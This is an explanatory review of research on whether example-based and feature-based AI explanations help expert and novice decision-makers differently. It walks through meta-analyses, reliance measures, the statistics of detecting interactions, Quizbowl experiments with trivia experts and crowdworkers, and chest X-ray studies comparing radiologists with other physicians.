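# Do AI explanations help experts and novices differently? The evidence on example-based and feature-based explanations

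## The forms of explanation, the meaning of expertise and how help is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of it deals with cases where a model gives AI advice, meaning a prediction or a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a doctor reads a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a loan officer sees a forecast that an applicant will default. The explanation is meant to help that person decide when to follow the advice and when to overrule it.

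So far the average benefit looks small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and estimated that adding an explanation to AI advice improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Such a small average could mean that explanations barely help anyone, or that they help some people and hinder others. Knowledge of the task could plausibly account for that difference, since a new bank employee and a lender with twenty years of experience may be able to use different information. Testing this requires experiments that vary both the person's expertise and the form of the explanation, and researchers have run few of them.

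### One loan application, explained twice

In an invented case, a bank's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 62%, so the AI advice is to refuse the loan. The applicant made two late payments in the past year, owes 42% of a year's income, and has held the same job for nine years.

A feature-based explanation shows which parts of the input counted for or against the output. A feature is a single item of input, such as the number of late payments, a word in a review or a patch of an image. The loan officer might see a bar chart with late payments at +0.9 towards default, debt at +0.6, income at +0.1 and the steady job at −0.7. An example-based explanation shows other cases, usually from the model's training data, that resemble the present one or are typical of the predicted class. The loan officer might see four earlier applicants with similar records, of whom three defaulted and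 one repaid.

Feature weights are easiest to get when the model is itself a weighted sum. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds the products to a constant. The bars in the chart are the terms of this sum. If the constant in the loan model is −0.4, the total is 0.5, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−0.5) converts to a probability of 62%. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used the weights from a model of this kind to highlight influential words in beer reviews.

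A neural network's output is not a simple weighted sum of its input features, so researchers approximate it with one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. The weights describe how the model behaves for applications similar to this one and may be wrong for others. SHAP, the other widely used method, credits each feature with the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to different combinations of the other features.

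Before producing an output, a neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. To find examples for an explanation, software compares the current applicant's list with those of past applicants and retrieves the applicants whose lists are closest. Because similarity is measured between these lists, two applicants with similar lists may not look alike to a loan officer.

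The two forms of explanation require different judgments from the officer. An officer who sees the weights has to decide whether two late payments should outweigh nine years in one job. If the explanation consists of cases instead, the officer has to work out what the four applicants share with this one, and whether the one who repaid is the closest match. Some experiments, such as one with the quiz game Quizbowl, show people both forms, and others compare them with each other.

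A rationale gives reasons for a recommendation in ordinary language, such as "this applicant has missed payments recently and already carries heavy debt". *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes one way of generating rationales, in which software puts an agent's action into words as if a human had taken it and were thinking aloud. This procedure does not guarantee that the stated reasons match the computation. A rationale may mention features or cite a precedent without being a feature-based or example-based explanation.

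All of these are what *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) calls local explanations, because each concerns a single output. A global explanation describes how the model works in general, such as how much weight it gives to late payments across all applicants.

### Who counts as an expert

Task expertise is skill at the decision itself, such as reading an X-ray. A person can have it without knowledge of machine learning, or the reverse, though the two are easily confused. A radiologist, for example, may have no idea how a neural network works. Ziadeh and Knoche add skill in data analysis as a third kind of knowledge and ask researchers to report all three for their participants, partly because many findings in the field contradict one another.

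Confusing knowledge of AI with expertise at the task can lead readers to misinterpret the literature. Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI, who watched robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava and explain their actions in words or numbers. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, especially the group with AI training. But the study varied only knowledge of AI and the type of explanation, not task expertise. Participants also judged the robots rather than making decisions of their own, so the study cannot show whether a skilled decision-maker needs a different explanation from a beginner.

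Researchers have several ways of establishing task expertise, and each brings its own trouble:

- Profession or training, as when radiologists and other physicians read the same images. Professions differ in habits and confidence as well as in skill.
- A rating, such as a chess player's. Ratings are fine-grained and rest on real results, but few occupations have them.
- A score on a test, or unaided accuracy, which is how often a person is right without any AI advice. This ties the measure to the task in hand. It misleads if the same few answers serve both to sort people and to measure their improvement, because people who were merely unlucky will land in the low group and then appear to improve.
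- Familiarity of the task, where people work on one problem they know from daily life and another they do not. The people can stay the same, but the task changes, and anything else that differs between the two tasks changes with it.

Experimenters cannot randomly assign expertise as they can explanations, with the partial exception of familiarity. A difference in results between experts and novices may therefore come from something other than their expertise.

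Experts are also scarce in this research, so most of what researchers know about explanations is about novices. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that 20 of them recruited lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. In many of the 22, the task was unrelated to anything the participants were good at.

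### Following advice, and following it at the right times

Overreliance means following incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Researchers count the two errors separately because an explanation can reduce one while increasing the other, and overall accuracy doesn't show how each changed.

Suppose the loan officer handles 100 applications and the AI advice is right on 80. The officer follows it on 72 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Underreliance is 10%, overreliance is 60%, and the officer gets 72 + 8 = 80 decisions right. Suppose an explanation then makes the officer more compliant but no better at spotting bad advice, so that they follow 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 82%, only because the advice is usually right, and overreliance rises to 70%.

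*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment that varied whether people received rationales but did not vary expertise. The rationales raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without a rationale and 37.7% with one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

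Simple agreement with the AI creates a further problem when experts and novices are under comparison. An expert who agrees with right advice may have known the answer already. To separate reliance from coincidence, many experimenters ask for a first decision, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision; Raees and Papangelis found some such sequence in 20 of their 22 studies. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that carry information:

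| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changes to right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of underreliance) |

Researchers cannot tell whether a person relied on the AI when the person's first decision and the advice agree. This count of overreliance is therefore stricter than the plain definition, since it leaves out people who were wrong from the start and whom the wrong advice confirmed. It also makes experts harder to study, because their first decisions are seldom wrong and researchers have few chances to see whether right advice would correct them. The procedure may also change the behaviour it measures. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating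 Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment in which people decided best when they had to commit to a decision before seeing the advice.

A more demanding standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Many apparent successes don't meet it. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI scored 87.0% alone. In their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, they matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person so that each could contribute something. The teams achieved complementary performance, but explanations brought no significant improvement over displaying the model's confidence, and they made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right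 or wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed the literature in *In Search of Verifiability* and judged that feature-importance explanations rarely produce complementary performance.

Bansal and colleagues varied the explanation but not the expertise, though their point about matching applies directly to comparisons between experts and novices. An AI that is right 80% of the time is far more accurate than a novice and roughly as accurate as a good expert. The novice can therefore improve a great deal by following its advice, while the expert improves only by choosing when to follow it, which is harder to learn from an explanation.

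### Liking an explanation is a different outcome

Many studies ask people which explanation they prefer, or how far they trust the system. These answers are easy to collect but can be misleading about which explanation helps more. Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals with AI advice on whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. Each person saw both pictures of similar plates, which are an example-based explanation, and a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which is closer to a feature-based one. The system that listed ingredients was preferred by 63% of people and trusted more by 65%. Overall accuracy did not differ between the two forms. But when the advice was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48% of the time with the ingredient list, the form most people preferred, compared with 63% with similar plates.

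The preference also varied with the task. When Buçinca and colleagues gave other participants the proxy task of predicting what the AI would decide, 62% preferred example-based explanations. The experiment varied the form of explanation but did not compare levels of expertise, so it does not show whether experts' or novices' preferences are more misleading.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether satisfaction ratings distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. Their 189 participants, nearly all new to the subject, practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security retirement benefits. After each practice problem, one group read a useful explanation ("this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later"), another read an empty one that restated the answer, and a third read none. On a later test without help, the group given useful explanations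 missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.05 years for the group given empty ones. The two groups were equally satisfied with the AI. The researchers varied the quality of the explanations but not their form or the readers' expertise. They note some evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than those of lay people.

Self-reported attitudes are some evidence of how people behave. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, and how often people follow advice does not show whether they follow it when it is right.

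### Three claims and one set of scores

The claim that experts and novices "need different explanations" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A hypothetical experiment shows how these meanings differ. Researchers give novices and experts the same AI advice, assign half of each group to example-based explanations and half to feature-based ones, and record how many decisions each person gets right.

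| | Examples | Features | Examples minus features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 62% | 56% | +6 points |
| Experts | 77% | 81% | −4 points |

They may mean that experts and novices gain different amounts from explanations. The table doesn't show whether this is so, because it has no column for AI advice without an explanation. If such a column showed novices at 50% and experts at 76%, novices would gain more than experts from both forms (12 and 6 points, compared with 1 and 5). Part of that difference could arise because someone at 76% has less room to improve than someone at 50%.

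They may mean that the best form differs between the groups, as it does in the table. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor, here the form of explanation, depends on another, here expertise. Its size is the difference between the two differences, 6 − (−4) = 10 points. This interaction is also a crossover, because the ranking reverses. An interaction can occur without a crossover. For example, if the experts had scored 79% with examples and 78% with features, the interaction would be 5 points, but examples would be better for both groups. If accuracy is the measure, a designer has reason to build two versions of a tool only when there is a crossover.

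Or they may mean that experts and novices prefer different forms of explanation. A questionnaire can establish that, but the meal experiment is a reason not to treat preferences as a guide to which form leads to better decisions.

### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose the invented experiment has 30 people in each of its four cells, and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 12 points. The sampling variance of each cell's average is 12²/30 = 4.8. The interaction combines four such averages, so its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(4 × 4.8), or about 4.4 points. An interaction of 10 points is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.4 to 18.6 points.

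This would still not establish a crossover. The gap within one group is the difference between two averages and has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The novices' 6-point gap falls just short of significance, and the experts' 4-point gap falls well short. The data would support the claim that expertise changes the relative merits of the two forms, but would leave open whether experts do better with features or equally well with both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap among the experts, the researchers would need about 140 experts for each form.

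The opposite mistake, which is at least as common, is to conclude that expertise matters because the difference between forms is significant among novices but not among experts. The methods blog Data Colada lists this among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions. If novices did 7 points better with examples and experts 4 points better, only the novices' result would be significant, but the two results would differ by just 3 points, which is less than one standard error.

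A reversal is comparatively easy to detect. An interaction is harder to detect when the groups differ only in degree, a case Gelman (2018) worked through in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. If N people are divided equally between two treatments, the estimated average effect, or main effect, has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation among people. If each half is then divided equally by expertise, the interaction has a standard error of 4σ/√N, twice as large. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times as many people. An interaction half that size must be estimated twice as precisely, which again quadruples the number of people needed, to sixteen times the original sample.

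In every row of the next table, an explanation improves accuracy by 4 points on average, but the rows differ in how that improvement is split between experts and novices. The standard deviation is again 12 points, and the target is again an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting the average effect takes about 280 people in every row.

| Gain for novices | Gain for experts | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
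|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0 points | 8 points | about 280 |
| 6 points | 2 points | 4 points | about 1,130 |
| 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | about 4,500 |

Half of those people would have to be experts, and recruiting 2,250 radiologists is unrealistic. The figure of sixteen is a rule of thumb based on an assumption about how large interactions usually are, as Gelman explains in his follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). A study with an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large, and the estimates that do reach significance exaggerate the true interaction more than threefold on average. In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, Sommet and colleagues (2023) examined 159 psychology studies from influential journals and found that their median chance of detecting a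 typical interaction was 18%.

One remedy is to show each participant both forms, so that differences between people largely cancel out. In simulations by Sommet and colleagues, such mixed designs raised the chance of detecting an effect by 75% with no additional participants, which helps when experts are hard to find. However, what someone learns from one form may carry over to the other. For that reason, Haag excluded experiments that gave the same people several kinds of support.

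An average over all users can't show whether experts and novices benefit from different forms of explanation. When Haag compared forms across the literature, feature-based explanations improved on AI advice alone by 0.11 standard deviations and example-based ones by 0.07, with no significant difference between the two. In the invented experiment, the overall averages are also close, at 69.5% for examples and 68.5% for features, even though examples lead by 6 points in one group and features lead by 4 in the other.

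## The Quizbowl experiment with trivia experts and novices

One real experiment produced a crossover like the invented one. In *What can AI do for me*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) had trivia enthusiasts (the experts) and online workers (the novices) play a quiz game with a computer teammate, and varied the form of its explanations. The single explanation that helped most was feature-based for the experts and example-based for the novices. The study appeared at a conference in 2019 and used an earlier kind of AI, a text-search system that matched quiz questions to stored documents.

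### A game about when to answer

Quizbowl is an academic trivia game that thousands of students play. Players hear or read each question word by word, and the clues run from obscure to easy. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, gives a practice question that opens with an economist's nearly year-long attempt to license a small garment workshop. It ends with the easy clue that he is a Peruvian economist who shares his name with a conquistador. The answer is Hernando de Soto.

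A player who thinks they know the answer buzzes, which stops the question. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5, so a player whose chance of being right is p can expect 10p − 5(1 − p) points from buzzing, which is positive when p is above one third. Waiting for another clue raises p, but an opponent may answer first.

The computer suggests answers as the question is read, and every few words the player has to decide whether the current suggestion is good enough to use. People and computers have different strengths in this game. A computer can trace an obscure quotation to its source, while a person can work out that an opera about an enchanted woodwind instrument must be *The Magic Flute*.

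### Three aids from one search

The system treated the words revealed so far as a search query. It compared them with a collection of Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, each labelled with the answer it was about, and gave more weight to words that are rare across the collection. The label of the best match became the system's top guess. Every four words the system searched again and updated the screen, which could carry three aids:

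| Aid | What the player saw | Position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | The ten best answers, each with a score | Left of the question | AI advice with a sign of its uncertainty |
| Evidence | Snippets of the stored texts that best supported the top guess | Below the question | Example-based explanation |
| Highlights | Marked words in the question that matched the best stored text | In the question itself | Feature-based explanation |

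The scores convey uncertainty, although they are not probabilities. For one question about a river, the Congo scored 0.199 and the Zambezi 0.112, which suggests a clear favourite. Ten low scores close together would suggest that the system was very uncertain.

The evidence and highlights both came directly from the search, so neither was an approximation like those LIME produces for a neural network. The software picked out the most important words in the best stored text and marked them wherever they appeared in the question. If a player had both aids, the software also marked the matching words in the evidence so that the two texts were easy to compare.

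### Who played, and what they saw

Each of the three aids could be on or off, which gives eight combinations, including one with no help. For each question, the software gave each player a random combination, favouring those the player had seen least. This allowed each player's performance to be compared across combinations. Feng and Boyd-Graber also collected 160 new questions, so that no enthusiast could have seen them before.

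The researchers recruited 40 experts through an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Experts could play as many questions as they liked and win prizes for finishing the set. Novices had to answer at least twenty and end with a positive score. After removing people who answered very few questions, they analysed 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices.

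Experts competed live against one another, and two opponents might see different aids on the same question. Novices played alone because Feng and Boyd-Graber judged the game hard enough for them without competition.

### How to read the regression

To separate the effect of the aids from the effects of the player and the question, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a linear model that predicted whether each answer would be right. The model had a coefficient for every player, every question and every combination of aids, and another for how much of the question had appeared when the player buzzed. For experts, it also included the number of active players and the accuracy of the best one. A positive coefficient for an aid means that right answers were more likely with it, after controlling for the other factors.

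Each combination has its own coefficient, so the model can show whether two aids work better together than their separate effects would suggest. As an invented example, suppose the coefficients were 0.10 for evidence alone, 0.05 for guesses alone, and 0.08 for the pair. The separate effects add up to 0.15, so the pair would have a "combo loss" of 0.07. In the experiment, novices did show a loss when they had guesses and evidence together.

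The main results were as follows:

| Outcome | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Best single aid for accuracy | Highlights | Evidence |
| Highlights and evidence together | An extra gain beyond the two separate effects | No extra gain |
| Best single aid for answering sooner | Highlights | Highlights |
| Change in buzzing with aids | More right answers early, without significantly more aggressive play | Much earlier buzzing, both right and wrong |

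Highlights and evidence each helped both experts and novices. The crossover is in which aid helped each group more, and it appears only in accuracy. Highlights did the most to make both groups buzz earlier, which matters because Quizbowl rewards speed.

Accuracy and speed are hard to separate here. The regression controls for buzzing position, so it compares answers given at the same point in a question, and this affects the ranking. If highlights lead a novice to buzz after 40% of a question instead of 70%, and the answer is wrong, the error may be attributed to the early buzz rather than to the highlights. A coefficient can therefore make an aid look better than it is when the aid encourages people to answer too soon.

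Without aids, novices buzzed much later than experts, as people who know less should. With aids, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could disregard its bad suggestions. This is plausible, but the evidence of overreliance is indirect because the researchers did not record a first answer before showing the aids. Novices also had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to trust, since buzzing early let them finish their twenty questions sooner.

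### Thoreau persuades, Copernicus does not

Two questions show how the retrieved evidence could help or fail. In one, players had to name an essay that inspired Martin Luther King and Gandhi, and whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. The system retrieved a passage saying that Thoreau had refused to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war, and had spent a night in jail. The highlighted words, such as "poll tax" and "refused", appeared in both the question and the passage, so a player could quickly see that both described the same event and answer *Civil Disobedience*.

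Twelve experts answered this question, eight of them correctly. The three who had the evidence all answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. No expert without it answered correctly until 72% had appeared.

The other question asked for the author of a book first published with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled "Ad Lectorem". The system correctly guessed Copernicus and showed evidence that the "Ad Lectorem" preface to his book "was not actually by him". This supports the guess, because Osiander wrote the preface, but a player reading quickly may notice the word "not" and see a contradiction. In a clear case of underreliance, three experts who saw this evidence rejected the correct guess and gave other answers before the halfway point.

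Feng and Boyd-Graber chose these cases to illustrate success and failure, and all the players in them were experts. The cases suggest that a similar example helps when its wording matches the question, but can mislead even an expert who reads it in a hurry when the wording doesn't match. We don't know whether the same sentence would have misled novices.

### How firm is the crossover?

The novices' ranking is based on only 600 answers, about 75 for each of the eight combinations. Even if the answers were independent and half of them were right, a difference between two combinations would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points for novices and about 4.5 for experts. The gap between evidence and highlights would have to differ by about 18 points between the groups to be distinguishable from chance. The model for novices also had to estimate nearly 200 coefficients, most of them for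 individual questions, from those 600 answers.

The experts provided more data than the novices, but the data are uneven. Seven experts answered all 160 questions, and their 1,120 answers make up 56% of all expert answers, so the ranking for experts largely reflects these seven very keen players. Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted separate models to the two groups and compared the results, but they did not report a test of the interaction.

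Even if the crossover is real, expertise is only one possible cause, because the groups also differed in several other ways.

The most obvious difference is that experts competed against each other while novices played alone. An expert who read a passage risked losing the question to an opponent, while a novice could read it at leisure. This alone could make evidence less useful to experts, even if both groups knew the same amount. If the conditions had been swapped, novices might have done better with highlights and experts with evidence.

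The screen layout made this worse because highlights always appeared in the question, where players were already looking, while evidence always appeared below it. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they could not expose players equally to every aid, and they suggest using an eye tracker to find out what people read. Comparing the feature-based explanation (highlights) with the example-based one (evidence) therefore also compares two positions on the screen.

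Experts also had more practice. They answered 66 questions each on average, compared with 20 for novices, so they had more time to learn what the aids were good for. The novice group included only people with a positive score. If novices lost 5 points for every wrong answer, they needed at least seven right out of twenty. People who used the aids poorly were more likely to fall short, so the remaining novices may have been better than most at using a computer's help.

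Another difficulty is that the evidence supplied facts as well as explaining the computer's guess. In the baseline, players had no help from the computer, and players who had an explanation did not always see its guess. Highlights alone could show a player that "poll tax" was important but not what it pointed to, which would help little if the player had never heard of Thoreau's refusal to pay it. The evidence, however, included Thoreau's name. An expert may need only to be pointed to the right clue, but a novice needs the answer, which a retrieved passage often contains or comes close to giving.

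That would be a real difference in how much experts and novices need information, but it would not show that novices find it easier to reason from examples. If the evidence helped in Quizbowl by giving away the answer, that advantage might disappear in other tasks. When a bank's software shows a loan officer four similar applicants, for example, none of those records shows whether the new applicant will default.

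### The researchers' own explanation

Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest a different reason for the results: experts use evidence more effectively than novices. Reading evidence means looking away from a question that is still unfolding, and experienced players probably know when they can safely do so. They can also tell whether a retrieved passage is relevant. The researchers add that highlights and evidence together may have been too much for novices to take in.

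This explanation fits the extra gain that experts got from the pair. It fits the single-aid ranking less easily, since evidence was the best single aid for novices, who supposedly use it less well than experts. The explanation and the ranking are compatible if experts gain more than novices from both aids but gain most from highlights. For example, evidence might add 8 points for experts and 5 for novices, while highlights add 10 for experts and 3 for novices. Experts would then use evidence better than novices do, even though highlights would help them more.

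However, in those invented figures experts also benefit more overall, whereas Feng and Boyd-Graber found experts less sensitive to the aids than novices. They attribute this to experts' confidence in their own answers. The hypothesis would be more convincing if experts had gained more than novices from evidence alone under the same playing conditions, but the experiment did not allow that comparison because only the experts faced opponents.

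### The 2022 tournament retested half the result

The closest thing to a replication is *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022), by the same researchers. It used an extended version of the same platform, with new players and a neural network in place of the search engine. It always showed the system's best guess, so that the effect of explanations would no longer be mixed up with that of seeing the guess. It also separated highlights in the question from highlights in the evidence, and added an "autopilot" signal advising players to buzz or wait.

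In this experiment, software called the selector chose which explanations each player saw on each question. It predicted how well a player would do with each of twenty possible configurations and updated its predictions as the player answered. It sometimes tried a configuration it had less data on, to test whether that one worked better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

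The selector was designed to maximise "expected wins", a score that gives earlier right answers more credit. A right answer halfway through a question scores 0.3, and one at the end scores 0.05. Twenty experts competed over 144 questions, and twenty crowdworkers played 60 questions each on their own. Other players saw a fixed or random set of explanations for comparison.

By the end of the experts' tournament, the selector showed question highlights most often among the explanations from the earlier study, followed by evidence and then the list of alternative guesses. Feng and Boyd-Graber had reported the same order for experts. The match is encouraging because the guess was always on screen and a different kind of model generated the explanations. But how often the selector shows an explanation is a less direct measure of its benefit than the accuracy of people randomly assigned to it. The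 experts were also still competing, so the retest did not remove the advantage that competition may give to highlights.

The order emerged only after about 60 questions. Until then the selector favoured the list of alternatives, possibly because players found it easiest to understand. The delay casts doubt on the original comparison, since most novices in the first experiment stopped after 20 questions. Their preference for one aid over another may have reflected being new to the interface as well as knowing little about trivia. The delay may also have occurred because the selector needed data before it could choose well.

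Feng and Boyd-Graber reported no such order for crowdworkers, so the finding that novices do best with evidence remains unreplicated. They wanted to train one selector on both groups, which could have tested whether it learned to show them different explanations, but Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, and competition makes it harder. Even if they had trained one, a score that rewards speed might have favoured highlights for novices too, because highlights made both groups faster in the first experiment.

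In the 2022 results, the groups benefited differently when explanations were chosen individually. Experts with selected explanations did better than both experts who saw every explanation and the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers without explanations did far worse than the AI. Those with selected explanations roughly matched it, but did only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation.

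### Language models as teammates

Later Quizbowl research has moved away from comparing experts with novices. In *Cheater's Bowl* (2022), experienced players used search tools to answer questions that a model had gotten wrong, but they had no AI advice to judge. Computers have also improved relative to humans. According to Carroll, four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat the University of Maryland's system by 190 points to 160 in May 2019, whereas on a recent set of questions the system was right about 70% of the time and humans about 55%. Experts could often improve on the computer's answers by overruling it in 2018, but they now have fewer chances to do so and must choose them more carefully.

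In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how experienced players handle newer AI teammates, which are built on language models. The 23 players had between one and more than seven years of competitive experience. They formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI systems. For each part of a bonus question, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written rationale, and gave a final answer. This sequence let the researchers measure reliance directly, which the 2018 experiment could not do.

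Teams were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% after seeing the AI answers. Always picking the better of the two AI teammates would have given 77.6%, so the teams achieved complementary performance. Underreliance (about 4%) and overreliance (below 2%) were rare overall. But when one of the AI teammates repeated a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch about 60% of the time.

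Rationales seem to have played a small part in these decisions. An experienced player on the research team watched recordings and noted what teams mentioned when they revised an answer. Agreement between the AI teammates accounted for 54.8% of cases, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and explanations for only 4.4%. Still, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when a rationale cited specific clues from the question. Citing clues is similar to highlighting them on the screen, so the finding is loosely consistent with the earlier results for experts. However, it is a correlation, since Gor and colleagues did not assign rationales at random, and an AI system that cites clues well may also be right more often.

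A more informal observation comes from the 2026 competition, which added questions with images (TRAILS, *QANTA 2026*). In *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, Das and Provath (2026) report that long or hedged explanations made people less willing to use their system's suggestions, so they shortened the explanations. Their goal was to get human captains to adopt the AI's answer more often, which is different from improving the captains' judgment.

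*AI, Take the Wheel* had no novices, but its teams differed in strength, and a team's skill at trivia did not predict its skill at using AI. Teams in the middle were best at balancing accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. One strong team rejected too much good advice, and one weak team accepted too much bad advice. This resembles Feng and Boyd-Graber's contrast between confident experts and trusting novices, but with nine teams, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Strong and weak teams were also often judging advice from different systems, because the lowest-scoring team chose its AI teammates first in each round.

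## Chest X-rays read by radiologists and other physicians

Medicine allows a fairer comparison than the Quizbowl experiment, in which the experts competed against each other and the novices played alone. Radiologists and other physicians often read the same X-rays. For example, an emergency physician on a night shift may have to interpret a chest X-ray before any radiologist has seen it, with far less training in reading images. Researchers can give both groups the same patients, AI advice and screen.

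### Arrows on six X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal medicine or emergency physicians in the United States and Canada. Each read eight chest X-rays online, along with a short note about the patient, a description of the findings and a proposed diagnosis. On four of the X-rays, chosen at random, arrows pointed to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The arrows were a feature-based explanation, although a senior radiologist placed them and no model was involved. The researchers told about half the physicians that the advice came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

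The experiment therefore varied expertise and whether there was an explanation, but not the form of the explanation.

Gaube and colleagues had to exclude two of the eight X-rays from the analysis. One was normal, so it had nothing for an arrow to mark, and a technical fault had removed the arrows from the other. All six remaining patients had something wrong with them, so the results don't show whether arrows help a physician recognise a healthy chest.

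| | Internal medicine and emergency physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from arrows | 5.7 points (p = 0.042) | 3.4 points (p = 0.120) |
| Gain from labelling the advice as AI | 4.2 points (p = 0.129) | 3.2 points (p = 0.155) |
| Accuracy with arrows and the AI label | 86.8% | 94.6% |

With arrows, non-radiologists made about one more correct diagnosis in every 18 X-rays. They also rated annotated advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, while the radiologists' ratings barely moved. The paper's title reflects this contrast, but a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and the regression did not include an interaction between arrows and expertise. The two groups' gains in accuracy differ by only 2.3 percentage points. The p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points for that difference, so the true difference could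 easily be zero or favour the radiologists.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference that the experiment could not establish. The radiologists were right so often that they had little room to improve, and on the hardest X-ray the arrows seemed to help them a good deal too. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that a radiologist who has read the written findings may already know where to look. An emergency physician may need the arrow to connect the words with a patch of grey on the image.

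A more serious limitation is that the advice was always correct. Physicians recorded a diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice, and Gaube and colleagues counted agreement as accurate, so the experiment could not distinguish accuracy from compliance. The figures would have been the same if the arrows had simply made people more willing to accept any advice. The researchers wanted to test advice under ideal conditions, and they worried that one or two errors among eight cases would lead participants to dismiss the adviser altogether. But in their earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject wrong advice. The arrows reduced underreliance, and their effect on overreliance remained unknown.

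### Boxes compared with typical cases

A later experiment, run in 2022, used the same eight X-rays but added wrong advice and a second form of explanation. The participants were 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 were internal medicine or emergency physicians. They believed they were working with an AI tool called ChestAId that performed about as well as experts, but the tool did not exist and radiologists had prepared its supposed output. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%.

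Some physicians saw a feature-based explanation, with boxes drawn around the parts of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis. The rest saw an example-based explanation, a second X-ray beside the patient's that showed a typical case of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The researchers called the boxes "local" explanations and the typical cases "global" ones. The second label is confusing because each typical case accompanied a single diagnosis. The ChestAId experiment varied both expertise and the form of explanation, as the Quizbowl study did and almost no other medical study of AI explanations has.

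| | Boxes (feature-based) | Typical case (example-based) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The boxes had a clear advantage when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either explanation, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the 429 diagnoses made with wrong advice were too few to detect a modest effect.

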